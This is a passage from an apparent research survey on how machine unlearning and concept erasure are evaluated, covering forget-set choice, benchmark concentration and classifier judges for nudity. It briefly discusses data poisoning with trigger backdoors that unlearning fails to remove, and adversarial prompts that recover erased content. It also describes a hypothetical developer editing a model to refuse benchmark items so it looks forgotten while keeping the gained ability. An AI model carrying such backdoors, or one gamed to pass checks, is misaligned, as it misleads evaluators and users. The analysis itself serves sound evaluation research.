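A retrained model, which has learned about other invented authors but not this one, would more likely guess. "Carmen Montenegro writes in the genre of Romance" matches seven of the ten words in the reference answer, in order, and scores 0.7 even though the genre is a guess. Even a model with no fine-tuning gets some overlap on such questions, and a retrained model would probably get more, because it has learned the style of the answers from the remaining authors. A model that refuses every question therefore scores far from the retrained model on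 the same measure that gives it a perfect score.

Anyone could tell the refusing model from the retrained one by asking a single question. If the model refuses only questions about certain authors, its refusals also reveal whom its developers wanted it to forget, which may be what a person who asked for deletion most wanted to avoid.

Comparison with a reference guards against this mistake, but researchers sometimes omit it. Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that use TOFU without its retrained model and count failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. These papers keep TOFU's questions but change the construct from influence removal to suppression.

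### What else the data taught

Training data can affect a model well beyond the questions anyone would think to put in a forget set. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained from training on the forget set and that extends beyond the set's examples. In their main example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model and later has to remove it.

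Suppose the model solves 50% of a set of hard problems before training on the reasoning traces and 65% afterward. The developer then edits it to refuse every problem in the unauthorized data. Its overlap with the traces drops to zero, and the edit gets a perfect score on a benchmark built from those problems. But the model still solves 65% of new problems, while a model retrained without the traces would solve about 50%, so the edited model has kept the entire benefit of the data.

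Under influence removal, the model must lose the extra 15 points. The usual retention test, which rewards an edited model for keeping its mathematical ability, would therefore reward this developer for keeping a gain that came from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method designed to preserve such an ability may be very useful but does not remove the data's influence. They recommend testing these abilities on new problems and comparing the results with those of the retrained model, instead of treating every loss as damage.

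In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when given a certain trigger. The victim cares whether the trigger still works, not whether the model can recite the planted examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the planted behavior, across several types of attack and model architectures.

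### When silence is the goal

Many developers do not aim to match a retrained model, and for some purposes they are right. If the worry is that a chatbot might explain how to culture a pathogen, what matters is whether users can get that explanation from it. A retrained model could be a poor guide here, because a model retrained without one set of papers on the subject may learn the same facts from others. Influence removal would then be complete, but the danger would remain. Retrained models may also invent plausible answers to questions that the deleted data would have helped them answer, and a company might reasonably prefer "I do not know".

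Yoon and colleagues grant most of this. They call non-disclosure a valuable and often sufficient goal when the purpose is only to control outputs. They object that researchers promise deletion and then report an overlap score near zero. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each came with its own guarantee and evidence. The choice of word therefore matters less than their title suggests, but the demand that researchers name a standard of success still stands.

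Suppression has to hold against the people who might want the content and the means available to them. A company that hosts a model on its own servers must consider rephrased questions, other languages and deliberate tricks. A company that publishes the weights must also consider further training by users. In both cases, evaluators should report how many harmless questions the model now refuses, because a model that refused every question would also withhold the content.

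Influence removal has measurement problems of its own. Where retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest naming a substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the data, or a smaller-scale retraining study. Even with a true retrained reference, evaluators compare it with the edited model on a finite set of prompts, so two models that agree on TOFU's questions can still differ on everything the benchmark leaves out. The reference defines success, but evaluators still have to show that the comparison would detect a failure.

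Once an evaluator has said which aim is in view, Kane's chain turns into a list of questions about the score.

| Inference | The step | The question it raises for unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From an output to a score | Does the judge respond to the target itself, or also to refusals, nonsense and changes of wording? |
| Generalization | From these prompts to others of the same kind | Would a different sample of questions about the same target give the same result? |
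| Extrapolation | From the test to the construct | For influence removal, does the model match the retrained reference, derived capabilities included? For suppression, does the content stay hidden from people who try to get it? |
| Decision | From the construct to an action | Is this enough to tell someone that their data is gone, or to publish the weights? |

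## Which concepts, questions and models the benchmarks sample

The second step in Kane's chain is generalization, and how far a forgetting score generalizes depends on what the evaluators sampled. Evaluators of both language models and image generators repeatedly use the same few targets.

### A handful of text benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues counted the forget sets used in their 72 papers, which came from a public reading list on language-model unlearning. Five sets accounted for nearly half of the evaluations: TOFU, WMDP, "Who's Harry Potter", PKU-SafeRLHF (question-and-answer pairs with safety labels) and TDEC (20,000 easily extracted passages from the Pile, a public training corpus). TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Papers that used any of the five received more than 80% of the citations in the collection, so citations are even more concentrated on these sets than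 evaluations are.

A newer count shows the same concentration. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the papers that used each of 18 text benchmarks: 31 for TOFU, 17 for WMDP, 10 for MUSE, 9 for "Who's Harry Potter" and none for eight of the others. Of the 49 different papers listed, 41 used TOFU, WMDP or both. That share isn't comparable with the 31% for 2024, because the lists leave out papers that used none of the 18 benchmarks. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models deployed as agents, still describes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as dominant, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares eleven editing methods on TOFU and MUSE alone.

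TOFU's 4,000 questions are a narrow sample because they all concern invented authors and, as *FAME* (2025) points out, are all in English. *K-Bench* adds that each of the dominant benchmarks tests a model through a single output channel, such as its direct answers or its choice among four options.

Papers run these benchmarks on a few small models. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) still uses TOFU's two original models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, and uses Zephyr-7B for WMDP. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* run TOFU on versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

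### From a request to a forget set

Most of these benchmarks also give the editing method the text to forget. A songwriter who wants a company's model to stop reproducing a song will name the song rather than the documents the model learned it from. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes requests about items that can be listed, such as clinical records, from requests about a whole domain, such as biosecurity. For a domain, someone must also decide what it includes, which is a policy choice, as Yoon and colleagues argue.

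*From Domains to Instances* proposes an "ideal" forget set that adds paraphrases and logical consequences of the unwanted text, including some that the model never trained on. Such a set suits suppression better than influence removal, because retraining can leave out only text that was in the training data.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, measured how much the choice of text matters. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025. They slid a window over each work and gave the model the window's first 100 characters. A window counts as extractable if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters. For each model, they sampled 50 works with at least 5% extractable windows and tried to suppress those works while keeping the others as extractable as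 before.

The model should also keep its factual knowledge of every work, including the suppressed ones. One of CleanSlate's 12,088 questions asks where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. A correct answer is a success in CleanSlate but would be a failure in a test of whether the model had forgotten the books.

Song lyrics are scattered widely across training data. In one training corpus, five-word matches cover 94.2% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the matches for the song come from at least 147 documents. Online copies include a Python file and a food review that includes the chorus. Lyrics can also match text older than the song. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after that corpus was collected, but seven-word matches cover about 20% of it because it quotes a poem from 1910.

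Jha and colleagues searched training corpora for text matching the 50 works and used the matches as the forget set for three editing methods: RMU, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. The first row below uses matches from a keyword search. The second uses the test windows themselves as the forget set. Each cell gives the reduction in extractable windows, first for the works to be forgotten and then for those to be kept, averaged over three models.

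| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| The test windows | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

SimNPO looks almost useless at forgetting and UNDIAL nearly perfect in the keyword results, but the two tie on the test windows. No combination was selective, since the works that should have been retained were degraded about as much as the targets. RMU is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might improve its results. Still, a comparison of editing methods on a supplied forget set holds only for forget sets chosen in the same way.

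Results also depend on the model. With keyword search and SimNPO, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 lost 43.1% of its targeted windows, while the 7-billion version lost 1.0%. Their target lists differed because the two models can reproduce different works, so size may not explain the whole gap. But if the same procedure can give such different results within one family, results on 7-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to larger ones.

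### The usual image targets

Researchers who propose a new concept-erasure method usually test it on a few familiar targets. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased nudity, Van Gogh's style, guns, churches and the tench, a fish that is one of ImageNet's categories. Their later paper on whether erasure survives further training, *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), kept three of these five targets, and its main tables cover only guns.

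Other researchers have built benchmarks to widen the sample. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 methods on three kinds of "not safe for work" content. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) introduces EraseEval and applies it to 11 methods. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench and applies it to five.

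| Paper | Targets | Base model | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Text Prompts* | Nudity, Van Gogh, gun, tench, church | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4,703 in a detailed nudity test |
| *Erased but Recoverable* | Nudity, Van Gogh, gun | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4,703 in a detailed nudity test |
| Chen and colleagues | Nudity, violence, horror | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5,637 |
| Fuchi and Takagi | 18 concepts in four categories | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1,000 captions for unrelated content |
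| Amara and colleagues | 10 objects, 15 artists, 8 members of a category, 10 word pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | More than 10 per concept, 10 images each |

All five papers rely mainly on two versions of one generator from 2022. *Beyond Text Prompts* tests its own method on three versions. After the method erased guns, 4% of ordinary gun prompts still produced a gun on version 1.4, and 0% did on versions 1.5 and 2.0. This suggests that the choice of version matters little, but the test covers only one method, one target and one family of models.

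A test for nudity alone would miss much of the unsafe content in Chen and colleagues' data. Three experts labeled each of the 8,015 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the 5,637 prompts. They found horror in 21.5% of the images, nudity in 16.0% and violence in 11.0%. The share of unsafe images also varied with the source of the prompts. The 500 prompts from the message board 4chan were all highly toxic as text, but only 23.1% of their images were unsafe, perhaps because many of the prompts were opinions with little to draw. Thirty prompts built from templates produced unsafe images 75.8% of the time, although most were less toxic as text. Where an evaluator finds prompts could therefore greatly change how much unsafe content an erasure method appears to have to remove.

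### Rankings change with the targets

In EraseBench, Amara and colleagues erase a concept such as "cat" and then request images of cats, of synonyms such as "kitten" and "tabby", and of related animals such as tigers and cheetahs. The model should no longer produce the first two but should still produce the third correctly. The benchmark repeats this for artists with similar styles, for members of a category (erase goldfish, keep koi) and for word pairs (erase the sun from "sun and moon"). CLIP classifies each image. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of target requests that yield images without the target, the percentage of synonym requests that do the same, and the percentage of related requests that still yield the right thing.

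| Method | Objects | Artists | Category members | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 61.7 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| UCE | 49.3 | 60.0 | 51.1 | **77.9** |
| Receler | **77.6** | 41.0 | 59.7 | 75.0 |
| MACE | 69.8 | **61.7** | **74.1** | 76.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.9 | 47.8 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

Receler would rank first in a paper that tested only objects and last in one that tested only artists. It uses adversarial prompts in training and erases thoroughly, but it also damages related concepts. After Receler erased an artist, CLIP recognized related artists' styles in 22.8% of images, down from 69.0% for the original model. UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly, erases less thoroughly but does little damage to similar objects. Erased objects still appeared in 41.8% of its images, while the score for lookalikes fell only from 85.0% to 82.7%. Amara and colleagues also show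 examples of damage to related concepts, such as distorted tree kangaroos after the erasure of koalas. The artist scores call for some caution because CLIP missed many styles even in the original model's images.

The usual check on unrelated captions can miss this kind of damage. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, the new method and an older one, Co-Erasing, both cut the success rate of ordinary requests for guns to 0%, and both had a CLIP score of 0.304 on everyday captions. But when asked for a camera, the model edited by Co-Erasing produced a recognizable one only 39.7% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the new method and 92.5% for the unedited model. The paper introduced both the camera test and the method that does best on it, so independent replication would help.

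EraseEval covers a wider range of both prompts and targets. For each erased concept, Fuchi and Takagi compute four scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the image still reflects the rest of the prompt. For example, after Elon Musk is erased, a prompt with his name should produce a picture of some other person. Another score is based on prompts that evoke the target without naming it. A model edited to remove Van Gogh's style, for instance, still used it when asked for "A painting of starry night". The other two use captions unrelated to the erased concept to measure image quality and how well the images match the text.

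The overall result is the geometric mean, $M = (M_1 M_2 M_3 M_4)^{1/4}$, so that one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. On objects, almost all methods did well on unrelated captions, but many did badly on the first two scores. Some methods that worked on most target concepts failed on others.

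Three other benchmarks broaden the choice of targets. According to Fuchi and Takagi, Six-CD covers general concepts, such as nudity and harmful content, and specific ones, such as styles, objects, celebrities and copyrighted characters. It also highlights innocent prompts with unwanted associations, such as a request for a model in an oil painting, which produced a nude about 13% of the time. Chen and colleagues list ten methods for UnlearnCanvas and seven for the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, and say both focus on objects and styles.

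### Why more images cannot replace more concepts

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that Cronbach later helped develop, shows what a small sample of concepts costs. Suppose an evaluator tests $C$ concepts with $m$ images each and reports the average score. If the concepts are a random sample of those the claim is about, the variance of that average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Cm},$$

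where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between concepts, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between images of the same concept, and $Cm$ is the total number of images. Extra images of the same concepts shrink only the second term.

The Co-Erasing results in *Beyond Text Prompts* allow a rough estimate of how much scores vary between concepts. After guns were erased, the model still drew phones, cameras and umbrellas correctly 53%, 40% and 56% of the time. After the tench was erased, it drew dolphins, whales and goldfish correctly 87%, 60% and 48% of the time. The variance of these six scores is about 264 squared percentage points, some of which comes from chance variation between images. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which here averages about 0.223, or 2,230 squared points. If each concept was tested on about 50 images, which is roughly consistent with the published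 percentages, chance contributes $2{,}230/50 \approx 45$. That leaves about 220 for real differences between concepts.

| Concepts | Images of each | Total images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 5.1 |

Using 100 times as many images of one concept would reduce the standard error by only a tenth, while spreading the original 50 images over ten concepts would halve it. These numbers are illustrative, because six concepts are too few to estimate a variance well, and the six come from only two edits.

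Testing rival methods on the same concepts removes some of this uncertainty. If churches are hard for every method to erase, including them doesn't favor any method. But the choice of concepts still affects the comparison if some are harder for one method than for another, as EraseBench suggests. In its tests, Receler beats MACE by 7.8 points on objects but loses to it by 20.6 points on artists.

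The formula also assumes random sampling, but Van Gogh is not a random choice. He is among the most famous painters, and a generator's training data probably contains far more work by him than by a living illustrator who might ask for erasure. Adding Monet and Picasso would increase $C$ without fixing this bias. But a developer who claims only to have removed nudity has no other concepts to sample, so the first term disappears and thousands of varied nudity prompts are the right design.

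### The case for narrow sets

The strongest advantage of narrow benchmarks is a clear ground truth. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) credits TOFU, but not WMDP or MUSE, with a forget set that is fully separable from the retain set. Thaker and colleagues found that even loose links between the two sets can make edited models fail. Separation is harder with real books. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* asks whether a model that must forget Harry Potter should also forget what wikis and blogs say about him. TOFU's invented authors avoid this problem, but they are unlike most things that anyone wants a model to forget.

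Shared targets also make results comparable. With the toolkit by Dorna and colleagues, researchers can compare a new method with a dozen older ones under the same conditions. If researchers chose their own targets, they could pick ones that favor their method, a concern Fuchi and Takagi raise about benchmarks published together with a new method. Some evidence suggests that TOFU's rankings are stable. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) cites earlier observations that methods keep broadly the same order across TOFU's three forget-set sizes, and on that basis skips the smallest. But all three sets contain the same kind of invented author, so this is little evidence that the rankings would hold for another kind of target.

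Computing time is the most common practical reason for a small sample. Every new erasure target requires a new edit, which took between 2 minutes (UCE) and 121 minutes (Co-Erasing) per concept in *Beyond Text Prompts*. Fuchi and Takagi left out methods that took too long and cut the usual 30,000 captions for unrelated content to 1,000. But computing time is a much weaker reason for testing few of the concepts that should survive. After erasing guns from a model, an evaluator can prompt it for cameras, phones, umbrellas and a hundred other things without editing it again. At about one image per second, generating 50 pictures of each of a hundred objects would take less than an hour and a half.

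## Image classifiers as judges, checked against labelled images

A wider sample of concepts helps only if the benchmark can determine whether each image still shows the target. For image generators, a classifier usually makes this judgement. Erasure looks more thorough than it was when the classifier misses the target, and less thorough when it detects a target that isn't there. Researchers can count both errors by running the classifier on labelled images.

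Three numbers summarize such a check. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of images with the target that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of images without the target that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain the target. Precision depends on the batch as well as the judge, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when few images contain the target.

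### Known images from three sources

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the usual judges on their image collection, DataIGM, which covers nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The images come from curated datasets used to train detectors, from LAION (the web images Stable Diffusion was trained on), and from Stable Diffusion itself. They generated the Stable Diffusion images from pairs of prompts, such as one for a naked man under a waterfall and one for the same scene without the word "naked", or one for a church by a river and one for a bird by a river. For nudity and for Van Gogh's style, the generated part of the test set has 4,000 images with the target and 4,000 without. For the two objects, it has 1,000 of each.

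The table gives results in percent. The CLIP rows come from a forced choice between two captions, such as "nude" and "properly dressed", or "church" and "bird".

| Judge and target | Recall, curated | Recall, LAION | Recall, generated | Precision, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, nudity | 49.9 | 51.1 | 56.9 | 99.6 |
| Q16, nudity | 38.7 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 88.4 |
| ResNet-50, parachute | 98.0 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 99.9 |
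| ResNet-50, church | 74.0 | 56.2 | 75.8 | 100.0 |
| CLIP, nudity | 59.3 | 77.8 | 99.4 | 69.5 |
| CLIP, Van Gogh | 60.1 | 67.0 | 78.8 | 94.4 |
| CLIP, parachute | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| CLIP, church | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.8 |

On generated images, the specialized judges almost never flagged an image wrongly, but they missed many that they should have flagged. NudeNet missed 43% of the images that the test set counts as nude, and Q16 missed 94%. The style classifier did well on paintings from WikiArt, the collection it was trained on, but on LAION and generated images only its precision stayed high. When a judge misses images that contain the erased concept, the erasure method looks more effective than it is.

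CLIP's forced choice made the opposite error on nudity. It flagged nearly every nude image, but a precision of 69.5% on a balanced test set means it also labelled about 44% of the pictures of clothed people as nude. The CLIP score is no better as a measure of forgetting. When Liu and colleagues plotted the scores of images with and without the target, the distributions overlapped so much that no cutoff would separate the two groups.

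### Labels from prompts and labels by eye

These recall figures depend on what the 4,000 "nude" images show. In explaining their CLIP test, Liu and colleagues say they label each generated image by the prompt that produced it. Elsewhere they call the dataset "manually-selected", but they describe no procedure for checking the generated images. With prompt labels, an image counts as nude even if Stable Diffusion generated a clothed person. If NudeNet correctly left that image unflagged, the test would record a miss.

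If only a share $q$ of the images made from "nude" prompts show nudity, NudeNet's measured recall is roughly $q$ times its true recall, because it hardly ever flags a clothed person in this test set. If $q$ were 0.8, the measured 56.9% would correspond to a true recall of about 71%. The published figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of true recall.

Liu and colleagues report a better check in an appendix to the paper. They picked 300 easily recognizable nude images from each source and reviewed by hand whether NudeNet had correctly labeled six kinds of exposed body part. NudeNet found at least one exposed part in 73.3% of the generated images, 68.0% of the curated ones and 58.0% of those from LAION. Of its 1,800 decisions on the generated images (six for each of 300 images), 11.9% were misses and 0.7% were false detections.

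These images were chosen for being easy, so 73% probably overstates NudeNet's recall on an average nude picture from Stable Diffusion, which likely lies between 57% and 73%. Relying on prompts as labels is less of a problem for churches. CLIP scored "church" above "bird" for 99.1% of the images made from church prompts, so Stable Diffusion rarely failed to depict one, and most of ResNet-50's misses must be genuine. Some may be near misses, because ImageNet has separate categories for monasteries and bell cotes.

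### Correcting a score for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $p$ be the true share of images with the target and $o$ the share that the judge flags. Flags come from images with the target that the judge catches and from images without it that trigger a false alarm:

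$$o = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{o + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

NudeNet's precision and recall on the generated images imply that it flagged only about 10 of the 4,000 clothed ones, which is a specificity of 0.998. If it flags 5% of an erased model's images, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.998 - 1}{0.569 + 0.998 - 1} = \frac{0.048}{0.567} \approx 8.5\%.$$

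With the hand-checked sensitivity of 0.733, the answer is 6.6%. Either way the erasure was somewhat less complete than it looked.

The correction does not change rankings as long as the judge has the same error rates on every model, because $o$ then increases linearly with $p$. Many evaluators rely on this. In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that absolute rates depend on the detector and its threshold, but they keep both fixed to control the comparison between methods. Besides a fixed judge, the comparison needs measurement invariance, meaning that the judge errs in the same way on every model compared. Liu and colleagues could not test this with DataIGM's labeled images because every generated image in the judge tests came from the unedited model.

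### When NudeNet flags puppets and armor

The opposite error appeared a year later in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which erases a concept by training Stable Diffusion to steer each image that contains it toward an edited copy that does not. The paper then runs several recovery tests on the edited model, including UDA, which searches for prompts that bring the content back, and TINA+, which looks for it without using any text. NudeNet, at a confidence threshold of 0.45, flagged 30.5% of the cases after UDA (36 of 118) and 19.5% after TINA+. A second judge, built around a vision-language model, found explicit content in none of them.

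Xiang and colleagues show eight of NudeNet's false alarms. The causes include male torsos, covered people, armor, puppets, textures that vaguely resemble skin, and blur, which the edited model sometimes produces where it would previously have drawn body parts. Xiang and colleagues count a blurred nude as erased if nobody could recognize the anatomy, which is a choice of definition.

The second judge, LlavaGuard, is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words. It gets two yes-or-no questions, one about whether explicit anatomy is recognizable and one about whether the composition as a whole is nude. An image counts as explicit only if "yes" has a clear lead on both questions. It also needs either a larger lead on the anatomy question or a NudeNet confidence of at least 0.70, so LlavaGuard is not fully independent of the detector it replaces.

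They set the cutoffs with the help of 83 labeled images and then reported the rule's accuracy on the same 83:

| | Judge says explicit | Judge says not explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled explicit | 15 | 4 |
| Labeled not explicit | 0 | 64 |

Recall is 78.9% and specificity is 100%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the cutoffs were fitted to these images. The sample is also small. With 19 explicit images, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 54% to 94%. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 4.6% would still classify all 64 non-explicit images correctly one time in twenty.

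Xiang and colleagues also found false alarms in their other tests. After they erased Taylor Swift, the celebrity detector identified her in 4%, 4% and 8% of the outputs from three recovery tests. They looked at all eight of these images and could not recognize her in any. The detector accepts the closest match on its list, so it can give a famous name to the face of someone who isn't famous. The published rates include these false alarms.

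They gave up on scoring the tench, which *Beyond Text Prompts* also erased, because the ImageNet classifier kept reporting a tench in fishing scenes, blurred objects and pictures of other fish. ResNet-50's nearly perfect precision in DataIGM did not reveal this problem, because there it had to tell churches from airplanes, cats and chairs. After the tench is erased, a model tends to generate something fishlike, which is much harder for a classifier to tell from a tench.

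### The same detector, different errors

Applying the correction to the TINA+ result shows how badly the two checks conflict. With DataIGM's error rates, NudeNet's 19.5% becomes

$$\frac{0.195 + 0.998 - 1}{0.567} \approx 34\%,$$

and the 30.5% after UDA becomes 53%. The other judge puts both at zero. Its own misses can't close that gap. To have a reasonable chance (5%) of finding nothing in 118 cases when 34% of them are explicit, it would need a recall of about 7%, far below even the pessimistic end of its interval.

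The more likely explanation is that NudeNet's specificity was much lower on this model's images than on DataIGM's. DataIGM's negatives are ordinary pictures of clothed people, whereas VisualErase produces blurred bodies and odd textures. The next table shows how much the corrected value of the 19.5% figure depends on specificity.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.569 | 0.998 | 34% |
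| 0.733 | 0.998 | 26% |
| 0.569 | 0.900 | 20% |
| 0.569 | 0.805 | 0% |

An unnoticed change of this kind can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two erased models both still produce nudity in 5% of images, and NudeNet detects 56.9% of those images for each model. If its specificity is 0.998 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, it will flag 3.0% of the first model's images and 12.3% of the second's. The second method would look four times worse only because NudeNet wrongly flags more of its strange images.

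Xiang and colleagues' results on ordinary prompts suggest that this happens in practice. They scored ten models with both judges, and the table shows the six whose images NudeNet flagged most often. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) is an early erasure method that hardly reduced nudity in this test. RECE is a later extension of UCE.

| Model | NudeNet at 0.45 | Vision-language rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.1% | 35.6% | 0.38 |
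| FMN | 88.1% | 33.9% | 0.38 |
| UCE | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| ESD | 21.2% | 2.5% | 0.12 |
| RECE | 15.3% | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| MACE | 10.2% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

For the unedited model and FMN, the second judge's rate is 38% of NudeNet's. At the same ratio, the second judge would have found explicit content in about 9% of UCE's images, but it found none. So at least one of the judges behaves differently on images from models whose erasure took effect. This need not be an error, since a partly successful edit may leave milder nudity that NudeNet flags and a stricter rule does not. But then the two judges measure different things, and a reader who sees only one judge's column can't tell mild nudity from a false positive.

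In the first row, putting NudeNet's 94.1% into the correction formula with DataIGM's error rates gives a true rate of 166%, which is impossible. A judge with 57% recall and hardly any false alarms would flag at most about 57% of images. The error rates from one set of prompts therefore did not carry over to another, even without any erasure, so 34% is not a reliable estimate of what VisualErase left behind.

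The second judge's accuracy probably does not carry over either. If the vision-language rule catches 78.9% of explicit images, then only about 45% of the unedited model's images were explicit, and NudeNet must have wrongly flagged nearly nine-tenths of the rest. More likely, the rule misses more explicit images than the check on 83 images indicated, or it counts only more extreme content as explicit.

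Even so, VisualErase probably did well on nudity. If NudeNet was right about every image it flagged from the unedited model, the second judge's recall was only about 38%. Even at that recall, it would be unlikely to flag none of the 118 cases if more than about 7% were explicit. This bound assumes that its recall is no lower on the edited model's images, which nobody has checked. People could have labeled all 118 cases in each test in an afternoon.

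### Thresholds and body parts

Even evaluators who use the same detector configure it differently. Jain and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both set NudeNet's threshold at 0.45. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) raised it to 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* because they considered the lower settings too prone to false alarms. On a fixed set of images, a higher threshold can only reduce the number of flags, so it trades fewer false alarms for more misses.

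The lists of body parts differ too. Liu and colleagues count six labels, including exposed male chests. Xiang and colleagues' vision-language rule excludes male chests, so an erased model that draws a shirtless man on a beach fails by the first definition and passes by the second. A developer who wants to block pornography and one who runs a service for schools might reasonably choose different definitions, but a model's score under one is weak evidence of how it would score under the other.

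These settings might explain why published scores for the same method vary so much. The percentages below are NudeNet's flag rates on MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity.

| Model | Jain and colleagues, 0.45 | Xiang and colleagues, 0.45 | Kil and colleagues, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 95.7 | 70.9 | 87.1 |
| ESD | 12.7 | 13.1 | 64.6 |
| UCE | 17.7 | 32.6 | 89.9 |
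| RECE | 13.3 | 22.8 | 46.7 |

The highest threshold goes with the highest rates for all three edited models, although on identical images a higher threshold would give lower rates. So something else differs, perhaps the exact weights, the words each edit was told to erase, or the detector version. For UCE the difference lies mostly in the edited model. Kil and colleagues also used a vision-language judge, which found full nudity in 65.1% of UCE's images and 63.8% of the unedited model's, so their copy of UCE had no visible effect on these prompts. A new method's score from one paper therefore can't be reliably compared with UCE's score from another.

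### Vision-language models as replacements

A vision-language judge has an advantage over a detector because it can be instructed to distinguish outcomes that a yes-or-no flag combines. Kil and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, sort each image into one of four classes. For nudity, "NotRelevant" means that no person appears, "Safe" that everyone is covered, "Partial" that some sensitive areas show, and "Full" that the nudity is explicit. Their safety rate includes only "Safe" and "Partial" images, so an image of noise, which NudeNet would pass, no longer counts as a successful erasure.

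This matters because some erasure methods remove nudity by removing the person. Using a separate object detector, Liu and colleagues found that after Receler erased nudity, as many as 38.6% of its images contained no human. When Kil and colleagues tested RECE on 79 adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell set, it produced no images with full nudity, and NudeNet flagged only 8.9% of its images. But 45.6% of the images had no person in them. These images did not match their prompts, whether they showed a coherent landscape or a smear.

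Kil and colleagues scored the same images with both judges, so the two judges can be compared directly. The results below, in percent, are for P4DN, a set of 151 adversarial prompts. SLD-Max, SAFREE combined with SGF, and Kil and colleagues' own method, EBSG, all steer the image during generation instead of editing the weights.

| Method | NudeNet at 0.8 | Full nudity (Qwen3-VL) | No person (Qwen3-VL) |
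|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 88.7 | 74.2 | 0.7 |
| SLD-Max | 71.5 | 25.8 | 6.6 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 6.0 | 25.8 | 4.0 |
| RECE | 13.9 | 1.3 | 28.5 |
| EBSG | 9.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-VL detected full nudity equally often in the outputs of SLD-Max and of SAFREE with SGF, but NudeNet flagged SLD-Max's outputs twelve times as often. Partial nudity could explain NudeNet's high rate for SLD-Max, but not its low rate for SAFREE with SGF. Either NudeNet missed more than three-quarters of the full nudity in the SAFREE with SGF images, or Qwen3-VL reported nudity that was not there. The top-ranked method also depends on the judge, since SAFREE with SGF comes first by NudeNet, while RECE and EBSG lead on full nudity by Qwen3-VL.

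Q16 produced an even sharper reversal on prompts about self-harm. It flagged only 13.3% of SLD-Max's images, the lowest rate of any method, but SLD-Max had the worst safety rate under the vision-language rubric, at 5.0%, because almost all of its images were either full violations or off-topic. Unlike the DataIGM test, this one used the kind of general unsafe content Q16 was designed for, so Q16's poor results on nudity are not the only reason for caution.

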